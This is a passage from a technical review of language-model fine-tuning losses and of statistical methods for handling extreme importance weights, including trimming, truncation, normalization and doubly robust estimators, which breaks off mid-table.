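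DFT can also hurt performance on tasks that take many actions. *PG-SFT* (2026) used it to train a Qwen3.5 model as a software agent. The model solved 54 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, before training and 40 after. DFT gave the most weight to tokens that were mostly dispensable words or fixed pieces of protocol. It suppressed the unlikely tokens, which were a mixture of stylistic preferences and key agent behaviors.

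### How much the model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues argue that the better loss depends on how well the model's existing predictions fit the task. They measure this fit by the average probability that the model, before fine-tuning, gives to the tokens in the training data. Their three main tasks were mathematics, medical reasoning and figfont puzzles, in which the model must read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The scores are average accuracies for mathematics and medical reasoning, and the share of exact matches for the puzzles.

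| Task and model | Average token probability | SFT | DFT loss (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, training with the DFT loss lowered the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones from 44.9 before training to 10.2, while SFT raised it to 82.5. Li, Qiu and colleagues explain that the DFT loss reinforces the model's confident guesses even when they are wrong.

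In mathematics, they traced most of the harm from SFT to the least likely tenth of the tokens. Keeping the ordinary SFT loss but ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 38.2, slightly higher than with the DFT loss. In a separate test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT on only the most likely tenth of the tokens also beat training on all of them. Those tokens contain little the model doesn't already know, which again suggests that much of the gain comes from sharpening.

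The better loss for the same data can depend on the model. In general instruction tuning with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, SFT won more comparisons at the smallest size and the DFT loss won more at the largest. Results on programming fit this pattern. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. Zhu, Su and colleagues found the opposite with the older and weaker LLaMA-2-7B, whose score on four programming tests rose from 20.3% to 26.4% after SFT but fell to 19.8% after DFT. The two experiments also used different training data.

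Li, Qiu and colleagues prove a version of the reversal, but only for the first instant of training and under strong assumptions. Their weak model gives every token the same probability, while their strong model usually gives the true token and the demonstrated token a combined probability of at least 0.55. Most real tasks lie between these extremes.

### Anchors and limits on change

If DFT ignores unlikely tokens and SFT pushes them too hard, a method in between might do better. Zhu, Su and colleagues blame DFT's failures on drift. Demonstrations that become likely get more weight, which makes them still more likely, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Their method, anchored supervised fine-tuning, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

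L = L_DFT + λ × KL(π_base ‖ π)

The penalty is large when the policy gives very little probability to tokens that were plausible under the original model. Zhu, Su and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions with λ = 0.05. Its average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training.

| Training examples | SFT | DFT | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
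| 30,000 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

DFT made the model worse with 10,000 examples but beat SFT with 100,000. Drift alone would not explain this, since ten times as many updates give the policy more opportunity to drift. Slow learning of unlikely tokens fits these results better. The anchor clearly helped, but not on its own, because adding the same kind of penalty to SFT lowered accuracy to 31.0% with 10,000 examples. The anchor also raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes.

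Zhu, Su and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less computation, adding α times the SFT loss to the DFT loss. Each token's weight is then its probability plus α, so with α = 0.05 a token with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.051 instead of 0.001. On medical questions, accuracy was between 34% and 37% across the values of α they tried. In mathematics, it fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as α rose from 0.01 to 10. A minimum weight for unlikely tokens seems to help when the model lacks knowledge, but a large minimum seems to hurt when the model already has the relevant skill.

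**Importance-weighted SFT**, by Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg, multiplies each demonstration's loss by q/π_ref, where q is an auxiliary distribution close to the current policy. If q starts as a copy of the reference model, every weight starts at 1, even for responses the reference model rarely generates. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, importance-weighted SFT scored lower than DFT for four of the five models but higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.6 against 37.2). On the medical tests it scored 33.0, about the same as SFT, while DFT scored 26.0. It also took about 16 times as long to train as SFT.

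**Proximal SFT.** Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit how fast a token's probability can rise. Their method maximizes

min( π(token)/π_old(token), 1 + ε )

where π_old is a recent copy of the policy and ε is 0.28. Once a token is 28% more likely than under π_old, its gradient is zero until the next refresh of the copy. A token that starts at 0.01 therefore needs about 16 refreshes to reach 0.5, while one that starts above 0.78 never meets the limit. The method slows the learning of unlikely tokens, but doesn't give them a small weight simply because they are unlikely.

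Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions raised its mathematics score from 20.1 to 35.9 with proximal SFT and to 36.8 with SFT. Its average on other tasks rose from 52.7 to 59.3 with proximal SFT but fell to 50.5 with SFT. Much of that difference came from an instruction-following test, where the score dropped from 78.1 to 69.8 with proximal SFT and to 33.5 with SFT.

Refreshing π_old matters because it lets a rare token become common over many rounds. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues kept π_old fixed at the original model, training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only from 11.3% to 13.0%. The score reached 19.4% with regular refreshes and 22.1% with SFT. The tokens that most often met the limit included "wait" and "alternatively", which are part of the long style of reasoning the data were meant to teach.

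### Chosen responses in preference pairs

The same dilemma arises in DPO, because the chosen part of its gradient resembles SFT. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* studies a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the rejected ones come from the current policy. When β is small, the sigmoid coefficient is close to one half for every pair. The rejected part of the gradient then averages to approximately zero, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This leaves an SFT update on the chosen responses, with the same implicit weight μ/π, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

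An experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was consistent with this result. On the UltraFeedback dataset, this form of DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the chosen responses alone. On the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% for DPO and 18.7% for SFT.

For a fixed dataset, the paper derives the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently of each other, that policy is

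π_DPO(y) ∝ [π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β) × π_ref(y)

The formula shows how DPO can make a rare response common. In the three-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.90 and C a probability of 0.01. Suppose C is chosen twice as often as it is rejected, and A is rejected twice as often as it is chosen. With β = 1, the odds of C against A rise fourfold, from 1:90 to 4:90. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, and C becomes more than 11,000 times as likely as A. At the optimum, a consistent preference can easily outweigh a low starting probability, whether the preference reflects quality or only a judge's taste, though real training usually stops well before that point.

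If a good response never appears in the data, the loss contains no direct signal to raise its probability. The paper states a theorem that this probability does not change at all. Strictly, only the response's logit stays fixed, and even that can change in a network with shared parameters.

#### Does the quality of chosen responses matter more?

To test this, the researchers ranked five responses to each prompt by quality, using a reward model, and trained the Tülu model on different combinations of them. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

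| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| low | worst | 25.8% |
| medium | worst | 26.7% |
| high | worst | 30.9% |
| best | worst | 36.5% |
| best | low | 34.5% |
| best | medium | 34.2% |
| best | high | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while varying the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9 points. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the first comparison mixes two effects. In further experiments, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was about the same, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

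These experiments varied response quality, as scored by a reward model, rather than probability under the policy, so they don't show that rare chosen responses are valuable. But they do show that giving unlikely chosen responses less weight risks discarding the part of the data that matters most.

A chosen response may not be worth copying, since it only has to be better than the rejected one. On Open Assistant 2, pairing low-quality chosen responses with the worst responses raised the AlpacaEval score slightly but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 74.3 to 66.5. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that even high-reward data impaired the mathematical reasoning of small models under both SFT and DFT.

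How closely a model already fits the chosen responses also affects how much DPO improves it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback and then ran DPO. DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2% to 17.0% after ordinary SFT, and from 11.8% to 23.3% after proximal SFT. Doubling the length of proximal SFT lowered the final win rate to 19.3%. Moderate learning from the chosen responses therefore prepared the model for DPO better than fitting them closely did.

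### When to keep the implicit weight

The implicit weight is useful when the chosen responses are reliable and contain facts, formats or behaviors the model lacks. Low probability then indicates what the model still has to learn, and multiplying by π removes that signal. The weight is harmful when the model can already do the task and the unlikely tokens are mostly errors or matters of style.

Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring the model's average probability on examples of the task before choosing a loss. This takes little compute, but they caution that probability can misrepresent ability when a model is confidently wrong. A correct answer then looks like noise, and only checking the answer itself can distinguish them.

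*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* uses such a check. For each question, the model generates two answers, and the demonstration's weight is one minus the share that a verifier accepts. Questions the model fails therefore get the most weight. This emphasis differs from DFT's but need not contradict it, because a model can fail a question even if it assigns high probability to most tokens in the correct solution. On carefully filtered demonstrations, this weighting raised Qwen3-4B from 76.4% with SFT to 79.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-1.7B from 52.2% to 57.4%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed at 24.2%. The method needs reliable demonstrations and answers that a program can verify, which most preference data lack.

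Better data may also make reweighting less necessary. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that unmodified SFT generalized well when the prompts were diverse and the demonstrations included step-by-step reasoning.

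## What has statistics learned about extreme weights?

The exact correction weight π/μ becomes extreme when the policy favors a response that the data rarely contain. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have dealt with such weights for decades. Their remedies reduce variance, but most add bias or change the quantity being estimated.

### Why small propensities inflate the variance

Suppose researchers want the average outcome if everyone in a population received a treatment. Person i has propensity eᵢ and would have outcome Yᵢ under treatment. Dᵢ is 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 otherwise. The estimator that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 is

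θ̂ = (1/n) Σ DᵢYᵢ / eᵢ

Each person contributes Y/e with probability e and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is therefore Y, and the estimator has no bias. But the variance of the contribution is

Y² × (1 − e)/e

If Y is 1, this variance is 1 at a propensity of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01.

Suppose a study has 1,000 people. In a common group of 900, each person has a propensity of 0.5 and would have an outcome of 10 if treated. In a rare group of 100, the propensity is 0.01 and the outcome would be 20. The true average is 11. Each treated person in the rare group has a weight of 100 and adds 2 to the estimate. On average one is treated, but 37% of the time nobody is, and the estimate is about 9. In 18% of cases two people are, and the estimate is about 13. The estimate has a standard deviation of 2.0, and the rare group causes 98% of its variance.

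### Normalization and stabilization

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator always divides by 1,000, even though the weights of the treated people add up to about 900 when nobody from the rare group is among them and to 1,100 when two are. Hájek's estimator divides by the actual sum:

θ̂ = Σ wᵢDᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢDᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/eᵢ

With two treated people from the rare group, Hájek's estimate is 11.8, compared with 13 for Horvitz–Thompson. Hájek's estimator is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two random sums, but it usually varies much less. If everyone had the same outcome, Hájek's estimate would equal that outcome exactly, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would still change with the sum of the weights.

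Stabilization replaces the 1 in the numerator of the weight. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define the stabilized weight as

sw = P(A = a) / P(A = a | L)

where a is the treatment a patient received and L stands for the patient's characteristics. Suppose 2% of all patients receive a certain dose and a particular patient had a 1% chance of it. Her weight falls from 100 to 2. If the characteristics had no influence on the dose, every weight would be 1.

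How much stabilization helps depends on the model fitted with the weights. If researchers estimate a separate average for each treatment, stabilization changes nothing, because it multiplies all the weights in a treatment group by the same number. Robins and colleagues explain that the remaining variability reflects a lack of information in the data. Stabilization helps when a simpler model connects the treatments, such as a straight line through 16 possible doses of an HIV drug. It is essential for a continuous dose, where the raw weights give estimates with infinite variance.

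Stabilized weights can still be extreme. In *Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis*, a study of Iranian patients, some exceeded 1,000,000.

### Trimming and overlap weights

Trimming drops people with extreme propensities. Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik (2009) derived the cut-off that minimizes the variance of the estimated treatment effect and found that 0.1 approximates it well, as Matsouaka and Zhou (2020) recount in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*. The resulting rule of thumb is to keep only people with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, so no remaining weight exceeds 10. In the example, this rule removes the whole rare group.

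Overlap weights smoothly shrink the influence of people with extreme propensities. A treated person has weight 1 − e and an untreated person has weight e, where e is the propensity. Someone who received the treatment despite a propensity of 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, compared with 100 under inverse probability weighting. The weighted groups represent a population in which each person counts e(1 − e) times, which is 0.25 at a propensity of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a propensity of 0.01. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas, 2020) compared the two methods in a wide range of simulations. Overlap weights had lower bias and error throughout, even when the propensity model was wrong.

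#### When the propensities miss something

Doctors sometimes withhold a treatment from a patient whose records favor it, perhaps because the patient is frail in a way the records do not show. This patient has a high propensity e for treatment but is untreated, so inverse probability weighting gives them a very large weight, 1/(1 − e). The largest weights can therefore go to the patients whose propensities are most misleading.

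Two trimming rules from pharmacoepidemiology address this problem. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (2026) applies Stürmer's rule by excluding people whose propensity is below the 1st percentile of the treated group or above the 99th percentile of the untreated group. Walker's rule first adjusts the propensity for how common each treatment is, then keeps only people whose adjusted propensity falls in a middle range.

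Stürmer, Webster-Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity Score Weighting and Trimming Strategies for Reducing Variance and Bias*, tested both rules and Crump's on simulated studies with four measured covariates. Some studies also had two unmeasured factors that changed the treatment of some patients at both ends of the propensity range. Without these factors, overlap weights had a relative efficiency of 123%, meaning they were as precise as untrimmed inverse probability weighting would be with 23% more patients. Crump's rule reached 112%. With the unmeasured factors, every weighting method gave biased estimates without trimming, and only Stürmer's and Walker's rules reduced the bias consistently.

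An earlier summary, *Comparison of propensity score (PS) weighting and trimming strategies to reduce variance* (Stürmer, Rothman and colleagues, 2018), found that the best trimming rule depended on what was missing from the records. When doctors withheld treatment from frail patients, overlap weights were more biased than ordinary inverse weights, and Stürmer's rule gave the lowest mean squared error. When doctors used the treatment as a last resort, overlap weights were less biased than inverse weights, and Crump's rule gave the lowest mean squared error.

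### Truncation

Truncation keeps everyone but lowers each large weight to a cap:

w′ = min(w, c)

Researchers often set the cap at a percentile of the weights. If the 95th percentile is 12, a weight of 100 becomes 12. They can also limit the propensities themselves. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (2026) gives the example of limiting propensities to between 0.05 and 0.95, so that no weight exceeds 20. A gentler option is to shrink all propensities towards their average. If the average is 0.5, shrinking by 5% raises a propensity of 0.01 to 0.0345 and lowers its weight from 100 to 29. Pohlmeier, Seiberlich and Uysal found that shrinking propensities produced lower error than several popular trimming rules over a wide range of simulations.

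Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, tested capping weights at a percentile, which they call trimming. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people for each of three scenarios and estimated the propensities in several ways. In the most complex scenario, a simple logistic regression left out important interactions between covariates. The bias in its estimate of the treatment effect was 30.3% without a cap and 6.5% with a cap at the 87th percentile, and the standard error fell from 0.102 to 0.080. Capping reduced the bias only from 11.6% to 9.0% with random forests, a more flexible method, and did not help with boosted decision trees. For every method, a cap below the best percentile increased the bias substantially.

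Random forests produced about as many large weights as logistic regression did, yet worked well without truncation. Lee and colleagues therefore blame wrong propensities more than large weights, and advise analysts to improve the propensity model first. Their results also show that truncation can reduce both bias and variance when the large weights are wrong. The usual tradeoff, in which truncation lowers variance but adds bias, applies when the weights are correct.

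#### A cap that rises with the sample

Truncating weights at a fixed percentile leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022) therefore suggests that truncation will help less in larger samples. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) uses a cap that grows with the square root of the sample size. For weights that average 1, the cap is 10 with 100 observations and 100 with 10,000.

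The argument for this rule has two parts. Bias arises only where the exact weight is above the cap, and that region contributes less and less as the cap rises. The variance is at most

c × E[h²] / n

where h is the quantity to be averaged and E[h²] is the average of its square under the target distribution. With c = √n, this bound is E[h²]/√n, which goes to zero even if the estimate without a cap has infinite variance. The result requires only that the cap grows without limit but more slowly than n.

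The best cap is higher when the weights have a heavier tail. A heavier tail puts more of the target distribution beyond any given cap, so the bias from capping matters more. Suppose the density of the weights falls in proportion to w^−(α+2). For α below 1, the variance of the weights is infinite and the best cap grows like n^(1/(1+α)). At α = 0.5 that is n^(2/3), which grows faster than the square root of n.

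Ionides tested this with a normal target distribution and samples from a narrower normal distribution. With 1,000 draws, the square-root cap's error was nearly as low as the best possible cap's. A cap that grew only as the fourth root of n did poorly in large samples because bias dominated its error.

#### The remedies compared on one example

The table shows each remedy's error in the study of 1,000 people, measured against the true average of 11. Every method except the first divides by the sum of the weights. Outcomes do not vary within a group, so all the variation comes from who received the treatment.

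| Method | Weight in the rare group | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 100 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hájek | 100 | 10.9 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Truncated at 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Truncated at 20 | 20 | 10.2 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Overlap weights | 0.99 | 10.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trimmed | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Normalization gives the largest improvement and adds almost no bias. A cap of 50 lowers the error a little further, but stronger remedies raise it. With 100,000 people, Hájek's estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, but a cap of 50 would still cause a bias of about 0.5.

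### Changed populations and misleading intervals

The trimmed estimate of 10 is wrong for the 1,000 people in the study but exactly right for the 900 who remain. In general, trimming estimates the treatment's effect on the people who remain. Chaudhuri and Hill (2024) note in *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* that this estimate also holds for the original population if the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

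Matsouaka and Zhou argue that the narrower question is often better. Some patients have extreme propensities because one of the treatments is clearly unsuitable for them. For example, the effect of breastfeeding on infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed has no practical meaning, and a larger study would not change that. In other cases, overlap is poor only by chance or because the propensity model is bad, and more data or a better model can fix this.

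Truncation also shifts the population, even though it removes nobody from the data. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (2025) estimated survival curves in 1,000 simulated datasets. Without truncation, the curves for people who were never treated varied widely. Truncating at the 1st and 99th percentiles, or at the 5th and 95th, made them steadier but biased. Truncation reduced the weights of the people who were the main source of information about situations in which patients rarely go untreated.

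#### Why fixed cut-offs break confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It contains the true value 95% of the time if the estimate is centered on that value and approximately follows a normal distribution. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2019) shows that small propensities can make the distribution far from normal, and that trimming, which drops the observations with small propensities, can shift its center away from the true value.

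If the share of people with a propensity below x is roughly x^(γ−1) for x near zero, a smaller γ means more people have very small propensities. At γ = 2, about 1% of people have a propensity below 0.01, and the estimate still becomes normally distributed as the sample grows. At γ = 1.5, about 10% do. The variance is then infinite, and the estimate follows a heavy-tailed distribution that can also be lopsided. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

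Trimming at a fixed cut-off makes the estimate normally distributed again, but around the wrong value. Suppose the trimming bias is 0.1 and the standard error is 1/√n. A 95% confidence interval then contains the truth 83% of the time with 100 people, about 11% with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000, because a larger sample narrows the interval without moving it closer to the truth. Even a cut-off that shrinks as the sample grows can fail if the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error. Ma and Wang therefore estimate the bias from people with propensities near zero and subtract it. They also find the shape of the estimate's distribution by repeating the estimate on many smaller subsamples.

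Chaudhuri and Hill trim observations by the weighted outcome Y/e rather than by the propensity e, because a large weight does little harm when the outcome is near zero. In their simulations, they needed to remove very few observations this way, whereas trimming by propensity required removing a substantial share of the sample. Ionides had advised against cutting off weighted outcomes because the largest ones contribute most to the true average. Chaudhuri and Hill in effect accept this objection, and they estimate the bias from trimming so that they can remove it.

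### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with an outcome model m, which predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics. To estimate the average under treatment, it averages

m(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ/eᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The weight now multiplies only the outcome model's prediction error. If the outcome model is right, these errors average to zero even when the propensities are wrong. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors correct for a wrong outcome model. With a large sample, the estimate is close to the true value if either model is correct.

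If the outcome model in the example predicts 10 for the common group and 18 for the rare group, the estimate is 10.8 plus 0.2 for each treated person from the rare group. It averages 11 and has a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's. If the model predicts 10 for everyone, the estimate still averages 11, but its standard deviation is 1.0.

Small propensities remain a problem because the prediction errors are still weighted by 1/e. Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, give an example in which a standard doubly robust estimate implied that taking part in a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, lowers people's net financial assets by $13,042. Two observations with weights of about 31 and 98 dominated the estimate.

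Trimming those observations makes the estimate depend on the outcome model again. Without the correction from the rare group, the estimate in the example is 10.8 or 10, depending only on what the model predicts. Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues tested trimming in 10,000 simulated studies of 10,000 units each, with a true effect of zero. The table shows how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect. A trimming threshold of 0.05 removes untreated units with propensities above 0.95.

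| Trimming threshold | Wrong propensity model | Wrong outcome model | Wrong outcome model, with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| 0.025 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 71.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.10 | 94.8% | 33.8% | 94.8% |

Trimming helped when only the propensity model was wrong but did great damage when only the outcome model was wrong, and an analyst usually does not know which situation applies. The bias correction in the last column fits a simple curve to the weighted prediction errors near the extreme propensities and uses it to estimate what the dropped units would have contributed.

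With this correction, the estimated effect of the 401(k) was a gain of $8,864. In four applications, existing methods had standard errors 1.8 to 6.6 times as large as those of the corrected method. At the top of that range, an existing method would need about 44 times as many observations to match the corrected method's precision. All four applications had weak overlap, and the gains would be smaller where overlap is stronger.

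### Choosing the threshold from the data

The best cap depends on the sample size, the tail of the weights and the outcomes, so several methods choose it by estimating the mean squared error. Ionides estimates the bias of a cap as the difference b̂ between the truncated and untruncated estimates, and minimizes

b̂² − Var(b̂) + Var(truncated estimate)

The middle term is there because squaring a noisy estimate exaggerates the bias. In the examples, this method did about as well as the square-root cap. Its weak point is that b̂ depends on the untruncated estimate, which is least reliable when the weights are extreme.

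In *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, Bembom and van der Laan (2008) report that their method for choosing the cap on weights improved efficiency by an estimated 7% in an applied study, enough to make a non-significant finding significant. Lee and colleagues warn that analysts could choose a cap to get the result they want. Fixing the selection rule in advance prevents this.

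Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, study a problem closer to preference tuning. They use past data to learn a policy, here a rule that assigns a treatment to each person. High variance can mislead the learner, because a poor policy that the data barely cover may look good by chance. In their example with 1,000 people, the learner chose the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time.

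Their estimator is doubly robust for people whose inverse propensity is below a threshold τ. Above it, the estimator uses the outcome model alone. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, and e is the probability of the treatment that the policy would assign, the mean squared error is at most

M² × [ P(1/e > τ)² + (2/N) × E[(1/e) × 1{1/e ≤ τ}] + 2/N ]

The first term limits the squared bias and the other two limit the variance. The expression 1{1/e ≤ τ} is 1 for people whose 1/e is at or below the threshold τ and 0 for the rest.

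In the earlier example, 10% of people have a propensity of 0.01. Leaving them to the outcome model adds 0.1² = 0.01 inside the brackets. Weighting them adds (2/N) × 0.1 × 100 = 20/N, which is 0.02 with 1,000 people and 0.002 with 10,000. The estimator should therefore weight them only if the sample has more than 2,000 people. Larger samples justify larger weights, as with the square-root cap.

Liu and colleagues minimize a version of this bound computed from the sample and derive an explicit formula for the best threshold for any policy. The bound is conservative because it allows for the worst possible outcome model. The method also assumes that the propensities are known.

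### Which lessons carry over to responses and policies?

When μ serves as the propensity, the correction weight π/μ is already a ratio of two probabilities and averages 1 over the data, like a stabilized weight, so further stabilization would add little. Normalization, which divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, also works here because it only requires the weights to be correct up to a common factor. It works less well in small batches, where a single large weight makes up most of the sum.

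The warning about changed populations also applies to preference tuning. Truncating π/μ at a cap c means training on responses in proportion to min(π, cμ). For the responses A, B and C from the earlier example, the policy's shares are 90%, 9% and 1%, and a cap of 2 changes them to 80%, 18% and 2%. Medical researchers can often defend such a shift because the patients who lose influence are those whose treatment was never in doubt, but here A loses influence, and A is the response users see most often.

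If half of a combined sample came from μ and half from π, a response from μ would have an overlap weight of π/(μ + π), which is proportional to the mixture weight that Ackermann and colleagues mention. These weights target the overlap between the data and the policy. In the example, the shares become 67%, 29% and 4%.

Other lessons depend on knowing μ. Epidemiologists can estimate propensities because many similar patients choose among a few treatments. A long response usually appears only once in a dataset, so its frequency reveals almost nothing about its probability. If the model that wrote the responses is available, researchers can use it to compute μ. For public datasets of mixed origin, they would have to train another model to estimate μ, and its errors would multiply over the length of a response. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a cap may be most useful then, because it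 limits the damage from wrong weights as well as the variance.

A reward model could serve as the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate, since it can score a response without using μ. But if it was trained on the same data, it is least reliable for responses that the data rarely contain. Those responses also have the largest correction weights, so both parts of the estimate would be unreliable for them.

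The rules for choosing a cap are harder to apply to training because they assume a fixed target and one final estimate, while training makes thousands of small estimates, one for each batch. The square-root cap is about 11 for a batch of 128 responses and about 358 for the 128,000 responses in 1,000 such batches. Random errors partly cancel across batches, while the bias from a low cap stays in the same direction, which favors a cap above 11. But the policy changes between batches, so the batches don't form a single large sample.

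A fixed cap can also become more harmful during training. Suppose a response accounts for one in 10,000 responses in the data, and its probability under the policy rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Its exact weight then rises from 10 to 1,000. A cap of 100 has no effect at first, but by the end it removes 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues' threshold would adjust because its formula depends on the policy, but it requires propensities, which public preference datasets lack.

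## Why are exact correction weights unusable for long responses?

A response's exact correction weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences between the policy and the data distribution compound with length. If each of 200 tokens is 0.95 times as likely under the policy as under the data distribution, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. If every ratio were 1.05, the weight would be about 17,000.

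The tiny weight is harmless by itself, since it correctly cancels an implicit weight of about 28,500. But exact weights average 1 over the data when overlap holds, so if most are tiny, a few must be enormous.

### How the variance grows with length

Let r_t be the ratio for the token at position t, π(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t is the text before it. The weight of a response with T tokens is w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T. Each ratio has an average of 1 over tokens drawn from μ, so its average square is 1 + v, where v is its variance. If the ratios are independent and have the same variance, the average squared weight is

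E_μ[w²] = E_μ[r₁²] × … × E_μ[r_T²] = (1 + v)^T

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the same formula with a different v at each position.

Suppose each position has two possible tokens. The data distribution gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, and v is only 0.01.

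| Tokens | Typical (median) weight | Average squared weight | exp(KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.37 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0066 | 21,000 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 0.00004 | 440 million | 22,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.000000002 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 500 million |

By the usual rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the average squared weight. For responses of 1,000 tokens, matching one response from the policy would take about 21,000 from the data.

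### The sample size that importance sampling needs

The variance can exaggerate the problem, because it depends heavily on huge weights that almost never occur. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a better measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the data distribution:

L = E_π[log w]

L is the average log-weight over the policy's own responses, measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. They proved that importance sampling needs about e^L samples if log w stays fairly close to its average. Somewhat more are enough, but far fewer are not. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^L never exceeds the average squared weight and can be smaller by any factor. In the 1,000-token example, e^L is 150, while the average squared weight is 21,000.

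Even by this measure, the number of responses required soon becomes impossible to collect. At a divergence of 20 nats, it is e²⁰, or about 485 million responses, which is 3.8 million batches of 128. A 500-token response reaches 20 nats if the tokens the policy generates are typically just 4% more likely under the policy than under the data distribution. For a preference pair with two such responses, the divergences add up to 40 nats, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

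The threshold is not sharp. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the theorem is more precise than the e^L rule and that its bounds also depend on how much the log-weights vary. In the two-token example, the divergence reaches 20 nats after about 4,000 tokens, and the log-weight then has a standard deviation of 6.3. One standard deviation changes the required number of responses by a factor of about 550, but even at the low end that number is about 880,000.

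Dividing by the sum of the weights does not avoid the sample-size requirement. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove nearly the same result for normalized weights. If the sample is too small by a factor of e¹⁰, there is a set of responses whose normalized estimated share is exactly 100% at least 99.3% of the time. The set's true share under the policy is close to zero if the log-weights are concentrated. This error is hard to detect from the sample because the responses with the largest weights are missing from it.

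The KL penalty in preference tuning does not keep L small either, because it limits the policy's distance from the reference model, while L measures the policy's distance from whatever produced the data. If the responses come from a third party, L can be large before the first update.

### Four ratios and what they correct

Reinforcement learning methods therefore often replace the exact weight with a less variable one. They multiply each token's gradient by an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome is than average, and by one of four ratios. The table gives each ratio's variance in the two-token example, for token 100 of a 1,000-token response.

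| Ratio | Formula | What it corrects | Variance |
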